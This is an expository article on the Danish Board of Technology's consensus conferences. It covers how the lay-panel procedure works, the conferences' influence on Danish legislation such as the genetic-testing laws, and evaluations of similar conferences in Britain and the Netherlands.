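# The Danish consensus conference: how it works, how it spread and what evaluations found

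## Where the consensus conference came from and how it is run

A consensus conference is a public inquiry in which a panel of citizens studies a disputed technology, questions experts and writes a joint report for politicians and the public. The panel usually has twelve to sixteen members, who have no special knowledge of the topic. The Danish Board of Technology (the Board), a public body that advised the Danish parliament, ran the first one in 1987. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) counted adaptations in at least sixteen other countries. Sclove is an American advocate of the method who initiated its first US trial, which may affect his judgements of it.

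The consensus conference is a method of technology assessment, the study of a technology's likely effects on society to inform public decisions. The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this work from 1972 to 1995. Its staff consulted technical experts and interest groups and typically took two years to produce a report. Participatory technology assessment lets citizens or affected groups help make the judgement, and in the Danish format the citizens write the conclusions themselves.

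### A technology board for parliament

In January 1981 four Social Liberal members of the Danish parliament, the Folketing, tabled a bill for an independent technology academy. Parliament took more than four years to get from this first proposal to a law. In *Forslag til Lov om et teknologiakademi*, Dybkjær, Baunsgaard and colleagues (1981) argued that new technology was changing people's lives before anyone had worked out the consequences. They also worried that a small circle could come to steer important parts of society simply because they understood highly specialised technology. The academy would give parliament an overall view of such effects and start a debate that engaged ordinary people.

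In January 1985 the Social Democrats made their own proposal, *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om teknologivurdering* (Korneliusen, Bjerregaard and colleagues, 1985), which listed information technology and biotechnology among the subjects for a new council. The party wanted seats for people affected by technology, such as consumers and employees, and money for different groups to carry out their own assessments. Officials already disagreed about biotechnology. When a committee on gene-splicing set out the technique's uses and hazards in *Genteknologi og sikkerhed* ("Gene technology and safety"), the environment ministry added a minority opinion on risk assessment.

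Hardly anyone disputed the need for technology assessment and public information, but politicians disagreed about what kind of body should provide them. The industry minister told Folketinget (1985) that rapid technological advance, with its effects on working life and business competition, had made both urgent. At the second reading of the eventual bill, a Social Democrat told Folketinget (1985) that members had put forward three proposals that session and that a majority had now agreed on one text. It became law on 6 June 1985, although the governing parties voted against it. The law created Teknologinævnet, the first form of the Board, with fifteen members from various councils and organisations. Finding those members was difficult and the Board started late, which is probably why Heierbacher's *The Danish Board of Technology* gives 1986 as the founding year.

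The argument was still going on in March 1988, the year after the first consensus conference, when Folketinget (1988) debated whether to postpone a review of the law and so keep the Board going. Bertel Haarder, the minister for education and research, said he had expected something like OTA, a link between parliament and the best expertise in the country. He thought parliament had instead built an adult-education association, and said Denmark already had a hundred folk high schools (residential colleges for adults) and did not need another. He objected in particular to a grant of 1.2 million kroner to the environmental group NOAH, which he thought had no expertise in gene technology. Jytte Hilden, a Social Democrat, replied that the Board was doing the job parliament had given it, and that she and Haarder had both helped give it the task of informing the public about biotechnology.

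The consensus conference grew out of Haarder's wrong turn. The Board had to inform citizens as well as legislators, so it had an obvious reason to involve citizens. When parliament re-founded the Board in June 1995 as a self-governing institution, Teknologirådet, promoting popular debate remained one of its legal purposes, according to a later bill in Folketinget to abolish the Board.

### From medical panels to lay panels

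The format came from medicine. In 1977 the National Institutes of Health, the US government's medical research agency, began holding consensus development conferences, at first to settle a controversy over breast cancer screening (Guston 1998, *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel*). A panel of mainly experts heard the evidence on a treatment and wrote a statement about it.

The Danish Medical Research Council and the Danish Hospital Institute copied the idea in November 1983, also starting with the early detection of breast cancer. By January 1989 they had held six such conferences, on subjects from tooth decay to senile dementia. Jorgensen's *Profile of the Consensus Development Program in Denmark* describes a three-day routine. On the first day about fifteen experts presented papers. On the second morning a separate panel questioned the experts for three or four hours,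 then withdrew to write its statement, often working into the night. On the third morning the panel read the statement out, corrected any factual errors and released it to the press.

Much of the later procedure was already in place, including the separation between the people who testify and the people who judge. This separation affected the outcome as early as 1983, when the questioning panel declined to recommend general mammography screening because it found no evidence of clinical efficacy, although the experts who had testified held the opposite opinion.

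Guston sums up the Danish innovation as replacing experts with lay citizens and widening the subjects from biomedicine to technology in society at large. Denmark's medical panels already mixed doctors and academics with journalists, politicians and patients' representatives, so the first point needs a small correction. The Board went further by excluding from the judging panel anyone with significant knowledge of the topic or a specific interest in it. It also gave the panel control of the questions, a change that gets less attention and may matter as much. In the medical conferences, a planning committee wrote the main questions, and the panel received abstracts two weeks ahead and met the experts the evening before. The Board's lay panel writes the questions itself and has two weekends to do so.

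### The procedure, step by step

The public part of a conference has lasted three or four days. The Danish Board of Technology's *A light-green agricultural sector* (1994) contains the final document of a three-day conference held from 23 to 25 November 1994 in Christiansborg, the parliament building. The gene therapy conference took four days, from 22 to 25 September 1995, in a Copenhagen theatre, according to the Board's *Consensus Conference on Gene Therapy* (1995). The steps below follow Sclove's description of the four-day version.

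When choosing a topic, the Board looks for one that worries people, that parliament will soon have to deal with, and that involves ethics, disputed science and policy. The topic has to be broader than the toxicity of one chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. According to Heierbacher, around 2002 the Board collected well over a hundred suggestions a year for all its projects from members of parliament, organisations, businesses and citizens. Its governors cut these to twenty, staff wrote two pages on each, and the governors then picked six or seven. Only one or two a year became consensus conferences. Part of the staff's job was to check whether another method would suit the subject better.

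Next the Board appoints a steering committee to oversee the conference's organisation. A typical committee has an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and a project manager from the Board. This mix is meant to stop any single interest from biasing the preparations. The committee's most concrete task is to screen the background paper that the lay panel will read.

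The Board recruits the lay panel by advertising in newspapers or inviting a random sample of 2,000 people. Candidates write a one-page letter about their background and why they want to take part. Between 100 and 200 usually reply, and the Board picks about fifteen who roughly reflect the population's demographics. Choosing people without prior knowledge or interest guards against panellists who arrive with a case to argue. The panel is still not a statistical sample, since everyone on it was literate and motivated enough to answer. Klüver (2025), in *The Consensus Conference*, describes the aim as wide diversity rather than representativeness.

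The panel then meets for a first preparatory weekend with a neutral facilitator, where it discusses the background paper and starts to draft questions. The paper, which the Board commissions from an expert, describes the political debate around the topic. The organisers probably influence the content most at this stage, because the panel reads their account of the dispute before it has asked any questions. That would explain why the steering committee screens the paper before the panel sees it.

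The Board uses the draft questions to decide which experts to invite. The expert panel includes scientists and engineers, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of groups such as unions, industry and environmental organisations. At a second weekend, the lay panel reads more and refines its questions. The Board then settles the list of experts and asks each of them for short written and oral answers in language that laypeople will understand. This order is itself a safeguard, because the lay panel's questions determine which expertise it hears.

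Accounts differ on how much of the process the citizens control. Klüver, who worked at the Board for many years, writes that they control every phase, from framing the topic to selecting the witnesses. *Scenario workshops and consensus conferences* (Andersen and Jæger, 1999) makes the narrower claim that the citizen panel sets the agenda for the conference. Sclove writes that the Board picks both the topic and the experts. These accounts are compatible if "framing" means deciding which questions about a given topic matter, and "selecting" means deciding what kinds of witness those questions call for. The Board still issues the invitations.

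At least one politician was suspicious of this arrangement. In the debate on re-founding the Board, Kim Behnke of the right-wing Progress Party, who had chaired parliament's committee on the Board for some years, said that the speakers at consensus conferences too often agreed with one another, so one knew the outcome in advance (Folketinget 1995). Kjeld Rahbæk Møller of the Socialist People's Party answered that the conferences he had attended had brought together very different opinions. He added that the Board had often invited members of parliament to help with the preparations and that they had made poor use of the offer. Neither man had counted how often speakers agreed, so the exchange is weak evidence either way, but it concerns the choice of speakers, which is the step that depends most on trust in the organisers.

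The public forum comes next, before an audience of journalists, politicians and anyone else interested. On the first day each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions from the lay panel and, if time allows, from the audience. The lay panel spends the evening going over what it has heard. On the second day it cross-examines the experts in public to fill gaps and press them where they disagree. The experts then leave, and the panel has until the end of the third day to write its final document, which is usually 15 to 30 pages long. The Board supplies secretaries and editing help but has no say over the content.

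On the fourth day the experts may briefly correct outright factual mistakes in the document, but they may not comment on its substance. This rule, taken directly from the medical conferences, helps prevent errors that would discredit the document without letting the experts argue for changes to its conclusions. The lay panel then presents the document at a national press conference.

### The first topics

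Sclove lists 24 consensus conferences that the Board organised between 1987 and 2005. The first thirteen were these:

| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 1987 | Gene technology in industry and agriculture |
| 1989 | Food irradiation; mapping the human genome |
| 1990 | Air pollution |
| 1991 | Educational technology |
| 1992 | Transgenic animals |
| 1993 | The future of private cars; infertility |
| 1994 | Electronic identity cards; information technology in transport; integrated production in agriculture |
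| 1995 | Limits on chemicals in food and the environment; gene therapy |

The Board's own publications support the listed dates where the two can be compared. Klüver (1998), in *Consensus conferences and technological animals*, cites the final document on gene technology as the Board's report number 4 of 1987. The animals conference took place in November 1992, but its final document appeared as report number 1 of 1993, so a list based on publication dates would put it a year later. The 1994 and 1995 documents on agriculture and gene therapy match the list. Jorgensen, writing after January 1989, described the genome conference as still to come, which indirectly supports its listed date.

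Jorgensen also mentions a consensus conference on water pollution, requested by the prime minister, that is not on Sclove's list. The Board's series may therefore not include every Danish conference of the period that borrowed the medical format.

### What the panels wrote: animals in 1992, the genome in 1989

The November 1992 conference dealt with genetically engineered animals, or "technological animals" in the Board's title. Its lay panel neither endorsed nor opposed the technology as a whole. It feared that patents on animals would encourage people to treat them purely as objects, and that this could be a first step towards treating human beings the same way. It also worried that altered animals in the wild might crowd out wild species or pass unwanted traits on to them.

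Although the panel had warned of ecological danger, it saw no appreciable hazard in putting engineered cows or other large domestic animals in fenced fields, and it endorsed deep-freezing animal sperm and eggs to preserve biodiversity. It told the press that engineering new pets would be entirely unacceptable, but that using the same methods to develop a treatment for human cancer was ethical. Sclove also cites a Danish conference report from these years, most likely the same one, whose panel deplored designing animals to withstand industrial farming but supported genetic engineering to help treat incurable diseases.

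Klüver, who was close to the organisers, took the 1992 document as evidence that lay people do "as fine a job as an ethicist could" when they can work on their own terms. The panel's positions support a narrower conclusion, that it distinguished a cow in a field from an animal loose in the wild, and a pet from a cancer treatment, and reached different answers for each.

The 1989 genome conference allows a more direct test, because OTA had published an expert study of the same subject in 1988 and Sclove compared the two reports. The chapter on social and ethical considerations took up 11 of the OTA report's 218 pages, and nothing of substance from it reached the executive summary. The Danish panel opened its report with social concerns and ethical judgements and returned to them on nearly every page. It recalled the eugenic programmes of the 1930s and asked for a public debate on normality,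 while OTA's analysts remarked that culture will always influence ideas of what is normal. The panel supported basic genetic research but also wanted more work on how environment and inheritance interact. Sclove concedes that such a comparison involves subjective judgement and that the OTA study had far more technical detail. A single pair of reports can't establish a general rule, but it gives a fair idea of what changes when citizens write the report.

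### What "consensus" means

Despite the name, the panel does not have to agree on everything. Sclove traces the term to an analogy with legislation. However divided a parliament is, it can enact only one policy on a given issue, and the Board wanted to know whether a varied group of citizens could agree on what that policy should be. The citizens usually agree on much of it. The final document identifies any points on which they disagree, and Danish final documents often include some.

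*The Danish Consensus Conference* (2026), a critical review of the format, distinguishes the consensus a panel seeks from a majority vote or a negotiated settlement. Panellists are supposed to talk until they share an understanding of the issue, rather than trade demands or outvote the minority. Klüver's later account simply describes the panel's report as representing consensus. Read alongside Sclove's account, this seems to describe the panel's aim while writing and most of the resulting text, since a panel that fails to agree on some point still publishes its report.

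The genome conference shows how a panel can record dissent. Its members feared that parents might one day seek an abortion on learning that a fetus was colour-blind or left-handed, and fourteen of the fifteen asked for a law against fetal screening for such conditions in most circumstances. The one dissenter could not block the request, but the panel could not present it as unanimous. Sclove argues that the method's defining feature is the cultivation of informed judgement, not consensus. Several foreign organisers seem to have agreed, since they dropped "consensus" from the name.

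## What the Danish record shows about influence on parliament and the public

Parliament did not have to follow a lay panel's advice, but advocates of the consensus conference often argue that it did so anyway. Sclove credits the panels of the late 1980s with leading parliament to keep genetically modified animals out of the first state biotechnology research programme, ban food irradiation for everything except dry spices, and limit genetic screening in hiring and insurance. Danish parliamentary papers allow a partial check on these claims. They best support the claim about genetic screening, but the panel was one of several influences on that decision.

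### What politicians and the public told researchers

In *Danish consensus conferences as a model of participatory technology assessment*, Joss (1998) drew on a postal survey of members of parliament and in-depth interviews to find out whether politicians used the conferences, and on a representative opinion poll to find out whether the public had heard of them. He concluded that citizen participation helps elected institutions to assess technology but can't replace their own assessment. He also thought it more likely to work where it connects with a strong and articulate civil society. Denmark seems to have met that condition, at least for biotechnology, where the Board subsidised more than 600 local debates in the late 1980s and early 1990s.

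Members of parliament generally spoke well of the conferences. According to Sclove, several members Joss interviewed eagerly pulled conference reports from their office shelves. This is decent evidence that they valued the reports, but it only weakly supports the idea that the reports changed any votes, since a politician has little reason to tell a visiting researcher that he didn't read citizens' advice. Kjeld Rahbæk Møller complained in 1995 that his colleagues had made poor use of invitations to help prepare the conferences, which suggests that they were less interested than the interviews imply.

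Sclove reports that surveys in 1995 found about 35 percent of Danes acquainted with the procedure. He calls this the cumulative result of a decade of conferences, although the first had taken place only eight years earlier. Thirty-five percent is high for a procedure that involved about fifteen citizens at a time. But people can know that consensus conferences exist without knowing what any panel concluded, so the figure measures publicity more than influence on opinion.

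Sclove makes a stronger claim about public opinion. A 1991 European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than citizens of other European countries to understand and support their national biotechnology policies, and he links this to several consensus conferences and the hundreds of local debates. But his own list includes only two conferences on biotechnology up to 1991. The local debates probably mattered more, because they reached far more people. Danes may also have supported the policies because they liked the content, whoever had suggested it.

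### Animals in the biotechnology programme

The government had planned its biotechnology programme before any lay panel met. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, his written statement introducing the proposal on 13 November 1986, Haarder (1986) told parliament that preparations had begun early that year. The programme was worth 500 million kroner over four years, according to a later government report to parliament. The money was meant to strengthen basic research, cleaner production and exports, and to inform people about the technology's possibilities and risks.

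The first consensus conference, in 1987, was on gene technology in industry and agriculture. Parliament afterwards decided not to fund gene technology on animals under the programme. Crediting the panel with this decision makes sense only if the panel had objected to such funding, and Sclove doesn't quote what it asked for.

The timetable left the panel little opportunity to change the resolution. Members gave the proposal its first reading on 4 December 1986. The committee reported on 7 May 1987 with three amendments, and the final reading took place on 21 May, according to Folketinget's *Anden (sidste) behandling af beslutningsforslag nr. B 44* (1987). To change the resolution, the panel's views had to reach members before the final reading, most likely through the amendments. After that, they could only have affected how the government spent the money.

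The panel's views at least had a channel, because the government's text, as put to Folketinget, required the programme's information and technology assessment work to be coordinated with the Board's. But others also addressed the committee. Its report, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om iværksættelse af et bioteknologisk forsknings- og udviklingsprogram* (1987), lists written submissions from the Danish engineers' association and from NOAH, the environmental group whose grant Haarder attacked the following year. NOAH could easily have raised doubts about engineered animals without help from a lay panel. The panel may well have strengthened a reservation that some members already had, but the sequence of events can't show that it created one.

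### Food irradiation

The irradiation claim is hard to assess, mainly because it is unclear what the law was before the conference. The conference took place in 1989, and parliament adopted a policy against irradiating food, with an exception for dry spices, which Denmark kept. In a committee report to parliament in the 1989–90 session, the Socialist People's Party objected to a food bill because it might indirectly approve treatments, such as ionising radiation, that were "not permitted in Denmark today".

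That remark leaves open whether parliament banned irradiation on the panel's advice, or irradiation was already unlawful and the panel helped to keep it that way. Helping to preserve an existing ban would still be a kind of influence, particularly if the European Community's food rules were pushing Denmark to allow irradiation, as the party feared. But Sclove doesn't show that parliament had been about to permit irradiation or that it tightened the rules after hearing from the citizens, and crediting the panel with the ban would require evidence of one or the other.

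### Genetic tests for jobs and insurance

The 1989 genome conference left a much clearer trace. In January 1991 Rahbæk Møller and three colleagues from the Socialist People's Party put forward a motion asking the government to introduce a ban on genetic tests in hiring, pensions and insurance. They wrote in the notes to the motion, Folketinget's *Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test* (1991), that the conference was one of the things that had inspired it. Parliament's research committee had held the conference with the Board, so some members had been close to it from the start. The party had already put forward much the same motion in the 1989–90 session.

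The movers had other reasons too. They wrote that many employers in countries such as the United States and Germany had begun to demand DNA analyses from job applicants to weed out people who would cope badly with conditions at work. They thought employers should improve a bad working environment instead of selecting workers who could survive it. Insurers already used medical examinations to identify what the trade called "bad lives", and the movers feared that inherited risk would divide the population further. They also mentioned that a new report from the Danish Council of Ethics, a public advisory body, had revived the debate.

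The motion did not take up the panel's request for a law on fetal screening. The politicians who proposed it acknowledged that prenatal tests raised ethical problems, but limited the motion to two areas where they thought the issue was fairly clear. They seem to have taken a subject and a general worry from the conference and then chosen for themselves which parts to act on.

Folketinget's *Betænkning over Forslag til folketingsbeslutning om anvendelse af genetiske test* (1991), the committee's report on the motion, records that the Social Democrats and the Socialist People's Party supported it. The Conservatives, the liberal party Venstre, the Progress Party and the Centre Democrats opposed it, arguing that nobody in Denmark used genetic tests for these purposes or planned to do so soon, and that too little was known about the tests. The Progress Party's member added that a ban would probably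 drive testing underground. The Christian People's Party kept its position open until the final reading on 25 April 1991, when, according to a later bill in Folketinget, its votes helped to carry the motion.

A resolution of this kind only instructs the government to bring forward a bill, and it took five more years to get a law on hiring. The labour minister introduced a bill in April 1992. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, his statement introducing a rival bill, Rahbæk Møller (1993) complained that the minister's bill had come too late in the session for parliament to finish it, and had so many defects that it met serious criticism inside and outside parliament. A committee that looked at both bills in September 1993 saw little point in banning one method, such as DNA analysis, when many kinds of examination can reveal inherited traits. It now wanted separate solutions for employment and insurance.

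Parliament passed the employment law in April 1996. It restricts employers' use of health information about employees, whether or not the information comes from a genetic test. In February 1997 the justice minister introduced a bill, Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om forsikringsaftaler* (1997), to stop insurers and pension funds from asking for or using information about inherited risk. Insurers could still ask about present and past illness, including illness in the family. The minister traced the bill back to the 1991 resolution and also cited a Norwegian law of 1994 and a Council of Europe recommendation of 1992. The official account of the bill's origins no longer mentioned the consensus conference.

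This is good evidence that the conference helped to put genetic testing on parliament's agenda, because the people who moved the motion said so at the time. They had no obvious need to flatter the Board, though Rahbæk Møller was a supporter of it. It's much weaker evidence that Denmark would not have passed such a law without the conference. The Council of Ethics was pressing the same subject, neighbouring countries were legislating, and the committee changed the law's design before it passed.

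### Gene therapy patents and Novo Nordisk

The gene therapy conference took place in September 1995, when human trials were increasing rapidly. The first had taken place in 1990, and the Danish Board of Technology expected more than 100 in 1995 alone. The Board wanted the lay panel to assess the treatment, including whether Denmark should allow it at all, and hoped to contribute to coming decisions in parliament and in research. Sclove doesn't include gene therapy among his examples of conferences that changed the law.

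One weakness in the procedure is that a lay panel has few ways to notice when the experts' answer is incomplete, and may drop the subject if it accepts the answer. At this conference, the experts told the panel that medical treatments could not be patented, and referred to Danish patent practice. That doesn't settle what patent offices elsewhere would allow, or whether a company could patent the materials that a treatment depends on. The experts' chance to correct factual mistakes on the last day doesn't help much, because it guards only against the panel's errors.

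The conferences might also have influenced companies. Sclove writes that Novo Nordisk, the Danish biotechnology company, re-evaluated its research and development strategies in the early 1990s after a lay panel favoured medical uses of genetic engineering over animals designed for industrial farming. His source is a telephone conversation in August 1995 with Lars Klüver, the Board's director, who had an interest in the conferences' reputation. Re-evaluating the strategies also does not necessarily mean changing them, and Novo Nordisk made medicines, so it had commercial reasons of its own to prefer treatments to farm animals.

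Sclove quotes a member of the Danish Council of Industry who said that a more critical environment had helped product developers foresee some negative reactions and improve their products early. This is some independent support for the idea that companies paid attention, but it doesn't confirm what Novo Nordisk did.

### Whether the accounts conflict

Horst and Irwin (2010), two scholars based in Denmark, were much more sceptical than Sclove. In *Nations at ease with radical knowledge*, they wrote that it is very hard to find recommendations from consensus conferences that went directly into public policy. Similarly, they wrote that members of the Council of Ethics often failed to agree, and that legislators usually disregarded their advice when they did agree.

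Much of the apparent conflict depends on the word "directly". In the genetic testing case, a conference inspired a motion that instructed the government, but the government's bill failed and a different law passed later. This counts as a success if the test is where the subject came from, but not if the test is whether the panel's recommendation became law. Guston, who evaluated the first US citizens' panel, separates "actual impact", meaning a change in a law, budget or other authoritative decision, from "impact on general thinking", meaning a change in policymakers' agendas, vocabulary or framing. The Danish record shows a reasonable amount of impact on general thinking but little clear evidence of actual impact. Sclove himself says only that conferences affect policy directly "in some cases".

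A parliamentary debate in March 1999 is an example of the looser kind of influence. Members were discussing a motion for an immediate ban on gene technology in farming and food, and one speaker cited the Board's conference on genetically modified food, which had just ended (Folketinget, 1999). The speaker said the conference showed how engaged and nuanced the public was, and that the lay panel wanted society to use biotechnology's possibilities but make sure it did so responsibly. The panel's report had reached the chamber within days or weeks. It may not have changed anyone's mind, since politicians also quote reports that support what they already think.

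The sources disagree about how regularly the conferences influenced parliament and how that influence changed over time. Horst and Irwin quote the sociologist Anthony Giddens, who wrote in 2007 that the conferences' findings enter parliamentary discussion "as a matter of routine" and have directly influenced decisions. The cases above are too few and too uncertain to support the word "routine". Horst and Irwin also report that the Board and the Council of Ethics both thought policymakers and the public were paying them less attention than before. Yet Klüver told Sclove in September 2009 that the Board's participatory work had more influence on policy than in the 1980s and 1990s, even if the novelty of the early conferences had sometimes earned them more press coverage. Neither account includes a count, and while the fading novelty could explain a loss of public attention, it doesn't explain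 why the Board also thought policymakers were paying it less attention.

### The last conferences and the end of the Board

After the thirteen conferences up to 1995, Sclove lists eleven more:

| Year | Topics |
|---|---|
| 1996 | The future of fishing |
| 1997 | Consumption and the environment; telecommuting |
| 1998 | Citizens' food policy |
| 1999 | Genetically modified foods |
| 2000 | Noise and technology; electronic surveillance |
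| 2002 | Testing our genes |
| 2003 | Assigning value to the environment |
| 2005 | Knowledge of the human brain; new genetically modified crops |

These bring his total to 24, with a peak of three in 1994. Horst and Irwin also date the most recent one to 2005, and say it was part of a larger European project with outside funding. Their description fits the brain conference, since Sclove mentions a citizens' deliberation on brain science that spanned nine European countries. The two accounts may therefore differ over which 2005 conference came last. The Board continued to involve citizens in other ways, with hearings on the health service in 2008 and a worldwide consultation on global warming in 2009. Counting these as consensus conferences would give a later date for the last one.

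The Board had opponents from early on. In November 1988, Kim Behnke of the Progress Party introduced a bill to abolish it. In the debate, recorded in Folketinget's *Første behandling af lovforslag nr. L 97*, Haarder said everyone knew he had not been an enthusiastic supporter of the Board.

A more serious threat came in 2002, when the new prime minister, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, used his New Year's speech to attack state-authorised "arbiters of taste" and warn of a tyranny of experts. Three weeks later the government published a list of committees to close. Horst and Irwin recount that the list included the Board, even though the Board presented itself as siding with citizens against elites. The Board survived with a smaller budget, and further cuts left it with substantially less money by the end of the decade.

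In May 2007 government, industrial, professional and civil society organisations wrote to the science minister in support of Danish participatory technology assessment, according to Sclove, whose source was Klüver. The chairman of the engineers' association wrote that the Board had brought perspective and nuance to the debate on technology. Despite this support, the decision to abolish the Board came in 2011, and parliament repealed its law in 2012. A private foundation continued its work and in 2023 merged into a new organisation, Democracy X. The abolition is little evidence of how much influence the consensus conferences had, because the Board had stopped holding them six years before the decision.

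## What evaluations of single conferences in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States found

Organisers abroad could copy the Danish procedure, but few had anything like the Board's standing with parliament. A science museum ran the first British conference, and a loose group of universities and non-profit organisations ran the first American one. The Dutch conferences came closer to the Danish arrangement.

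The evaluators asked different questions. Joss followed the British conference from the planning stage, three Dutch researchers measured what people learned from the second Dutch one, and Guston interviewed nearly everyone involved in the American one. Such studies can show whether a conference was workable and whether those attending learned anything, but they can't show much about policy, because none of the evaluators had a similar case without a conference to compare. If a law had changed afterwards, they could not have said whether it would have changed anyway. A lack of effect is easier to establish, because if nobody involved can name a decision that changed, there probably wasn't one.

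### Britain, 1994: plant biotechnology

The UK National Consensus Conference on Plant Biotechnology took place in London from 2 to 4 November 1994. The Science Museum organised it, and the Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council (BBSRC), a government body that funds biology research, paid the £86,000 cost. Parliament's technology office had no official role, although its director sat on the steering committee. Parliament was not considering any decision on the subject at the time.

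The organisers advertised in regional newspapers and received more than 400 applications for sixteen places. The Independent reported at the time that they chose the sixteen at random, but according to the Open University's free online course *Achieving public dialogue*, the steering committee picked a cross-section by age, gender, education, home area and interest. The second account is more likely because it matches the Danish practice the organisers were copying. The panel included a road sweeper, an airline pilot, an A-level student and a retired engineer, according to the Open University's *Consensus conferences*.

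After two preparatory weekends the panel had seven questions, including how plant biotechnology might affect consumers, what moral problems it raised and whether anyone could regulate it effectively. Times Higher Education reported that the experts who answered them included John Beringer of the committee that controlled releases of genetically altered organisms, Ed Dart of the company Zeneca Seeds and Sue Mayer of Greenpeace. The panel then wrote an eight-page summary without outside intervention.

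The panel's eight-page report listed benefits and risks of the technology without endorsing or rejecting it. The panel thought British regulation was among the most stringent but could be better. It wanted compulsory labelling of genetically modified food, and it opposed any extension of patent rights, which put it at odds with government policy. The organisers announced that the panel had given the field its qualified support. The Genetics Forum, a campaign group, published extracts under the title "Whose consensus?" to show how far the panel differed from the government. Because both sides could use the report to support their positions, it was probably not going to settle much between them.

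Joss attended the steering committee's meetings as well as the panel's, so he could see how the organisers made their choices. He later recounted that the BBSRC had been reluctant to sponsor a conference and agreed partly because genetically modified crops seemed the least contentious part of biotechnology. Civil servants objected that crops were not then a matter of policy debate. Two members of the steering committee tried to keep people they considered extreme opponents of biotechnology off the list of experts, but failed, as Mayer's presence shows. Joss and John Durant, the Science Museum's assistant director, also recorded that panellists talked among themselves about who controlled biotechnology, including who set research priorities and who was accountable for them. In the final document, these worries mostly became points about safety controls and patents.

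Critics charged that the sponsor, the BBSRC, had a stake in the technology and had shaped the exercise. The BBSRC funded research in the field, and one of the experts, Dick Flavell, came from there. The Independent reported that at the first preparatory weekend the panel heard from industry and from academic groups working on plant genetic engineering. Derrick Purdue, who analysed the conference in 1996, argued that the chairman treated supporters of biotechnology as knowledgeable about almost everything, while activists had to prove their expertise. He also wrote that the organisers told the panel to produce a single report with no minority views.

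There is fairly good evidence that the sponsor influenced the topic, since Joss reports that the BBSRC agreed to pay because the topic was safe. The evidence that it influenced the verdict is weaker, because a panel merely repeating its sponsor's views would have had little reason to oppose wider patents. The ban on minority views may have mattered more than the funding, because any panellist with a radical objection had to persuade fifteen other people or drop it. The Open University similarly describes the panel's report as informative but not particularly innovative, and blames the need for agreement.

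Durant argued for the conference before it began. In *Science Consensus Conference* (Durant, 1994), he wrote that general elections let people choose a government but give them little say until the next election, and that politicians meanwhile appeal to "public opinion". He thought opinion polls were a poor guide on technical subjects, because people's instant answers to a pollster in the street reveal little about what they would think after studying global warming or infertility treatment. A consensus conference, he said, would give people the time and information to form a view. His example of a conference that had influence was the Danish genome conference, a sensible choice because it is the best documented.

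He also set two tests in advance. The conference would succeed if it showed that experts who disagreed could talk constructively with lay people, and if it convinced decision-makers that citizens' considered views were worth taking seriously. It seems to have passed the first, since a seed company's scientist and a Greenpeace scientist answered the same panel's questions in public. The second is more doubtful. The BBSRC's chief executive, Tom Blundell, congratulated the panel and promised to take its findings into account in funding discussions, and a Labour MP, Anne Campbell, said that Parliament might learn from the non-adversarial method. But the Open University, citing Durant's own later judgement, describes the influence on policy as negligible. His judgement is convincing because he had every reason to find an influence. Environment ministry officials did find the report useful for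 defending their regulations against industry and other ministries, a small effect that an evaluator could easily miss.

The press paid more attention, with 128 press reports and 25 radio broadcasts, although television did not cover the event itself. The organisers had worked on it for eighteen months and employed someone full-time to deal with the media. When supporters met in July 1995 to review the conference, Durant said that there was so much rhetoric about democracy and so little reality that anything resembling the real thing attracted attention. In *Creating the citizen scientist*, Jon Turney (1995) concluded that one or two more experiments, at about £80,000 each, would be worthwhile. He took the British panel as evidence that people can understand science well enough when they have a reason to.

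Most of what is known about the conference comes from people who had some connection with it. Marris and Joly (1999) observed in *Between Consensus and Citizens* that this was true of consensus conferences generally, and that the resulting studies dealt mainly with practical matters. According to CORDIS's *Public participation in science*, the Science Museum published Joss's evaluation in a volume with money from the European Community's biotechnology research programme. His research therefore started from an interest in making the method work, but that doesn't make his observations wrong, and several of them are unflattering to the organisers.

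Durant continued to argue for the method after its weak first result. In October 1999 he wrote, in *Participatory technology assessment and the democratic model of the public understanding*, that the public was somewhat disillusioned with science and was demanding more say in how it was applied. He thought that policies would last only if they rested on informed debate and some equality between scientists and everyone else, and that this required new procedures. The 1994 conference's lack of influence doesn't refute this argument about what a democracy needs, but it does count against the idea that a well-run conference will get the government's attention without help.

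### Britain's second attempt, 1999: radioactive waste

The next British consensus conference, in 1999, was about managing radioactive waste, a subject on which the government badly needed advice. Two years earlier Nirex, the company responsible for disposing of nuclear waste, had failed to get planning permission for the first stage of an underground store near Sellafield. Nirex helped to fund the conference, along with the government's Office of Science and Technology and the Natural Environment Research Council, and a consultancy, UK-CEED, organised it. The Open University credits this conference with much more influence on policy than the first British one.

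Bias in how a conference is organised matters more when the conference has more influence. In *The issue of framing and consensus conferences*, Wallace (2001) argued that the British conference started from the fact that nuclear waste exists and needs a solution, and so left out the question of whether Britain should keep producing it. Wallace was a scientist at Greenpeace, which opposed nuclear power, so she had a stake in the issue. She conceded that the panel could choose its own questions and witnesses, that the organisers had told the panel it need not reach a consensus, and that its report agreed with each side on some issues.

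Wallace reports that the panel tried to avoid campaigners on both sides by calling "independent" consultants. It questioned three about the future of nuclear power, and all three favoured it. The panellists had not expected this and found it frustrating. Nobody had warned them that most consultants in the field worked for the nuclear industry. A lay panel that chooses its own witnesses can still get a one-sided hearing if it doesn't know who employs them. Panellists also told Wallace afterwards that they had felt responsible for finding a solution, whatever their formal instructions, although one member took a minority view.

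### The Netherlands: animals and human genetics

The first Dutch conference, in 1993, dealt with animal biotechnology. The Dutch parliament had not asked for it but received the results through the Rathenau Institute, the national technology assessment organisation. The second, in 1995, dealt with human genetics research. It had a stronger official tie because it was managed by the Platform for Science and Ethics, which several ministries had set up at parliament's request.

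The Dutch mainly changed the purpose of the conference. Klüver, speaking for the Danish Board in 1995, said it was "uninteresting to register non-agreement", because everyone already knew that people disagreed. Turney wrote that the Dutch organisers were less concerned with consensus and treated their conferences as occasions for public debate. For that purpose, the effect on the audience matters about as much as what the panel writes.

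This probably explains why the Dutch evaluators studied the audience as well as the panel. Mayer, de Vries and Geurts (1996), in *Effects of participation*, evaluated the human genetics conference with a quasi-experiment, which looks for the effect of an event without assigning people to it at random. They collected fuller background information than Guston had for the American panel, including people's religion and their behaviour in matters related to the topic. They found that both panellists and audience members had learned from the conference.

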